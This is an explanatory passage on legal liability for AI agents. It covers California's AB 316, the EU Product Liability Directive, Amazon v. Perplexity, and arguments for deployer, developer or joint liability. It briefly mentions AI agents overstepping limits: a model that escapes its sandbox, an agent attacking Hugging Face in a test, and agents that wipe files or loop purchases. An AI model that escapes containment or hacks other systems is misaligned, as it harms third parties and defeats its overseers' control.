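Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses agency law mainly to identify what can go wrong when people delegate work to AI. The agent may have information its principal lacks, have too much discretion, or fail to serve the principal's interests. Principals can manage human agents with incentives, monitoring and penalties, but Kolt doubts these will work as well on AI agents, which act very quickly and whose decisions are hard to interpret. For example, cutting the invoice agent's budget as a penalty would make it stop sooner without reducing its errors.

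### California's rule on autonomy as a defence

California law now bars the argument that failed for Air Canada. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from claiming in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026). Baker McKenzie (2026) sees the statute as part of a wider US trend towards holding the people and organisations behind an agent accountable.

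AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another party was at fault. In the price leak, the software firm could not blame the agent's independence, but it could try to show that the company had turned off email approval. The statute therefore makes the agent's settings, and the records of who changed them, more important in court.

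Srinivasan points out a gap in liability when one agent uses others. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second company's agent to check a delivery, and that agent hires a third company's translation agent. If a mistranslation leads to a wrong payment, nobody chose that combination of agents in advance, and each company may have records of only its own part. AB 316 prevents all three companies from blaming the AI but does not determine which should pay. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records of each handover so that courts can trace the cause.

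The scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay provide a theoretical basis for the same approach. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to its developer, deployer or user without treating the system as a person. The law already does something similar when it attributes employees' intentions to a corporation. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts consider, among other things, how far the agent departed from its instructions and whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles. These factors help decide whether the conduct was legally intentional, but not which of several companies should be held responsible.

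### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. EU countries must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

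The manufacturers of a product and of a defective component can both be liable, so an injured person may be able to bring one claim against the company that built the product and the developer of its model. Each can owe the full amount, and neither can use a contract to exclude that liability. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company does not comply. This should help claimants who cannot see an agent's logs or the developer's test results.

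However, the Directive covers only some kinds of harm. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. The competitor in the price leak could not claim, since it is a business and lost only profit. The customer in Melbourne whose gym booking was cancelled by someone else's agent could not claim either. A person whose agent wiped her family photos probably could, if she proved a defect.

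A deployer that only uses a product is not its manufacturer, but it can take on a manufacturer's liability by substantially modifying the product outside the original manufacturer's control. If no other rules define such a modification, the test is broadly whether the change alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. Giving an agent access to a terminal that the manufacturer did not plan for might count as a substantial modification, even where the AI Act would not make the deployer a provider. No court has yet applied the new rule to an agent's tools.

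### Is the user's permission enough on another company's site?

An agent often works on a website whose owner never agreed to its presence. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading American case on whether the user's permission is enough to allow this. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity that the assistant was not allowed in its store, and the companies disagreed over Perplexity's decision not to identify the assistant as an AI agent.

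Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop sending its agents into Amazon's systems, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). She found strong evidence that Perplexity's assistant entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's authorisation.

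The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals cancelled that order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers. The browser runs on the user's computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access.

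The court therefore never had to decide whether a customer's permission outweighs Amazon's refusal. Smith stressed that the ruling covered only access under the two hacking laws, on the facts before the court. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and whether, on other facts, the company might control the assistant enough to count as accessing Amazon itself. An agent that browses from its provider's own servers, as ChatGPT Agent does, could lead to a different result. Amazon remained free to regulate access through its terms of service.

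MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September. Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity later that month and blocked Meta's assistant Muse. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that unauthorised agents violated the conditions those customers had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta says that Muse cannot see passwords.

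On 1 December, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of Amazon's amended suit against Perplexity but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). A user's permission has therefore helped Perplexity against one kind of claim on one set of facts, but it doesn't give agents a general right to enter sites that exclude them. A company whose agent shops or files forms on other sites should still check those sites' terms.

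### The case for making deployers answer

In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that legal duties should follow from the decision to delegate. An organisation that lets an agent act without prior human review has chosen to give the agent authority, so the organisation should define the limits of that authority in advance. Reviewers must also have enough information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. On this view, if an agent made 200 automatic payments before a clerk could press the stop button, having the button would not relieve the company of responsibility.

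This position fits the invoice agent well, because the company chose the payment cap, the accounts and the hours of supervision, and can change them at any time. If the developer covered every loss, the company would have less reason to prevent mistakes. It could loosen the tighter limits in the earlier calculation and save the $30,000 a year they cost in staff time.

But a deployer cannot inspect or retrain the model, and may not know that an update has made it worse. Contracts can leave deployers with the cost anyway. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one major provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Small deployers may also be unable to pay. If the invoice company alone is responsible and goes bankrupt, the competitor gets little or nothing.

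Customers may still try to recover their losses from the agent's provider. Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that should buy 10 chairs at $100 each but gets stuck in a loop and buys one chair 1,000 times. The customer spends $100,000 instead of $1,000. To get past a contractual cap on damages, the customer may claim that the provider was grossly negligent. The provider could reply that the loop would have stopped if the customer had set a spending limit.

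### The case for making developers answer

Developers know the most about how their models behave, and they can correct a fault for all their customers at once. For example, no deployer could have retrained Mythos 5 to stay inside its sandbox as reliably as Mythos 5.2 does in Anthropic's tests. A developer that had to pay for such failures would have a stronger reason to find them before release, and it could spread the cost over millions of users through its prices.

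Two recent essays in *Just Security*, an online law and policy journal, find current liability law too weak. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) identifies gaps in liability that are especially serious for model developers. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three legal changes to hold AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

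The main objection to holding developers liable is that a developer cannot foresee every harness, tool and password that customers will connect to its model. If it had to pay for all the harm that results, it might forbid useful work or charge careful customers more to cover harm caused by careless ones. A developer that publishes its weights could not withdraw the model from a reckless user. These objections are strong against liability for every harm, but much weaker where the developer knew of a dangerous tendency and failed to warn its customers.

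The attack on Hugging Face is an easier case, because OpenAI both trained the models and ran the test. California is one of a dozen states suing the company over its alleged lack of safety measures, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*. In the same article, the security expert Bruce Schneier compares an agent to a dog, whose owner is responsible if it bites someone. The comparison fits OpenAI's own test, but it doesn't settle who the owner is when one company trains and hosts the model and another decides what it can access.

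The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, could extend civil and criminal liability to both builders and operators when their agents hack others. Vogel describes it as covering those whose agents recklessly cause damage. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so an operator that resumed a test after a security alert would be more exposed to liability than one that had no warning.

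### The case for joint liability

Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any responsible party, and the parties then divide the cost among themselves. Suppose a court finds the company 50% at fault for the $80,000 price leak, the software firm 30% and the developer 20%. If each owes only its own share and the company is bankrupt, the competitor gets $40,000. Under joint and several liability, the competitor still gets $80,000, and if the other two split the cost in proportion to their fault, the software firm pays $48,000 and the developer $32,000.

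This arrangement protects the victim, who had no say in the settings and can't see how the companies divided their work. It also gives developers and product builders a reason to check whom they supply and to offer safer defaults. But it can be unfair to the party with the most money. The developer in the example pays twice its share because another party went bankrupt, and it might have had to pay the whole $80,000 if the software firm had failed too. A deployer with few assets may also have little reason to be careful.

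Mandatory insurance could reduce both problems. Keith reports that the Washington panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance for American nuclear accidents. For ordinary agents, an insurer could charge less to a company that caps payments and keeps good logs. But insurers would need failure rates to set those prices, and only developers and large product builders can currently collect them.

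Liability could also depend on how autonomously the agent works. Soder and colleagues (2025) propose classifying agents by autonomy, drawing on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act. Under that law, when an authorised car drives itself, the company behind the self-driving system is responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driving seat is generally not criminally responsible. By analogy, a user who approves each payment would carry more of the responsibility than one whose agent was sold to run unattended.

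The analogy is weaker when the deployer can choose the level of autonomy. A regulator authorises a car to drive itself under set conditions, but the invoice company can remove an approval step with one click. If removing that step also shifted liability to the developer, the company would have a reason to make its agent more autonomous than is safe. A liability rule based on autonomy would therefore have to use the highest level the developer or product builder approved for the task, and make the deployer liable for anything beyond it.
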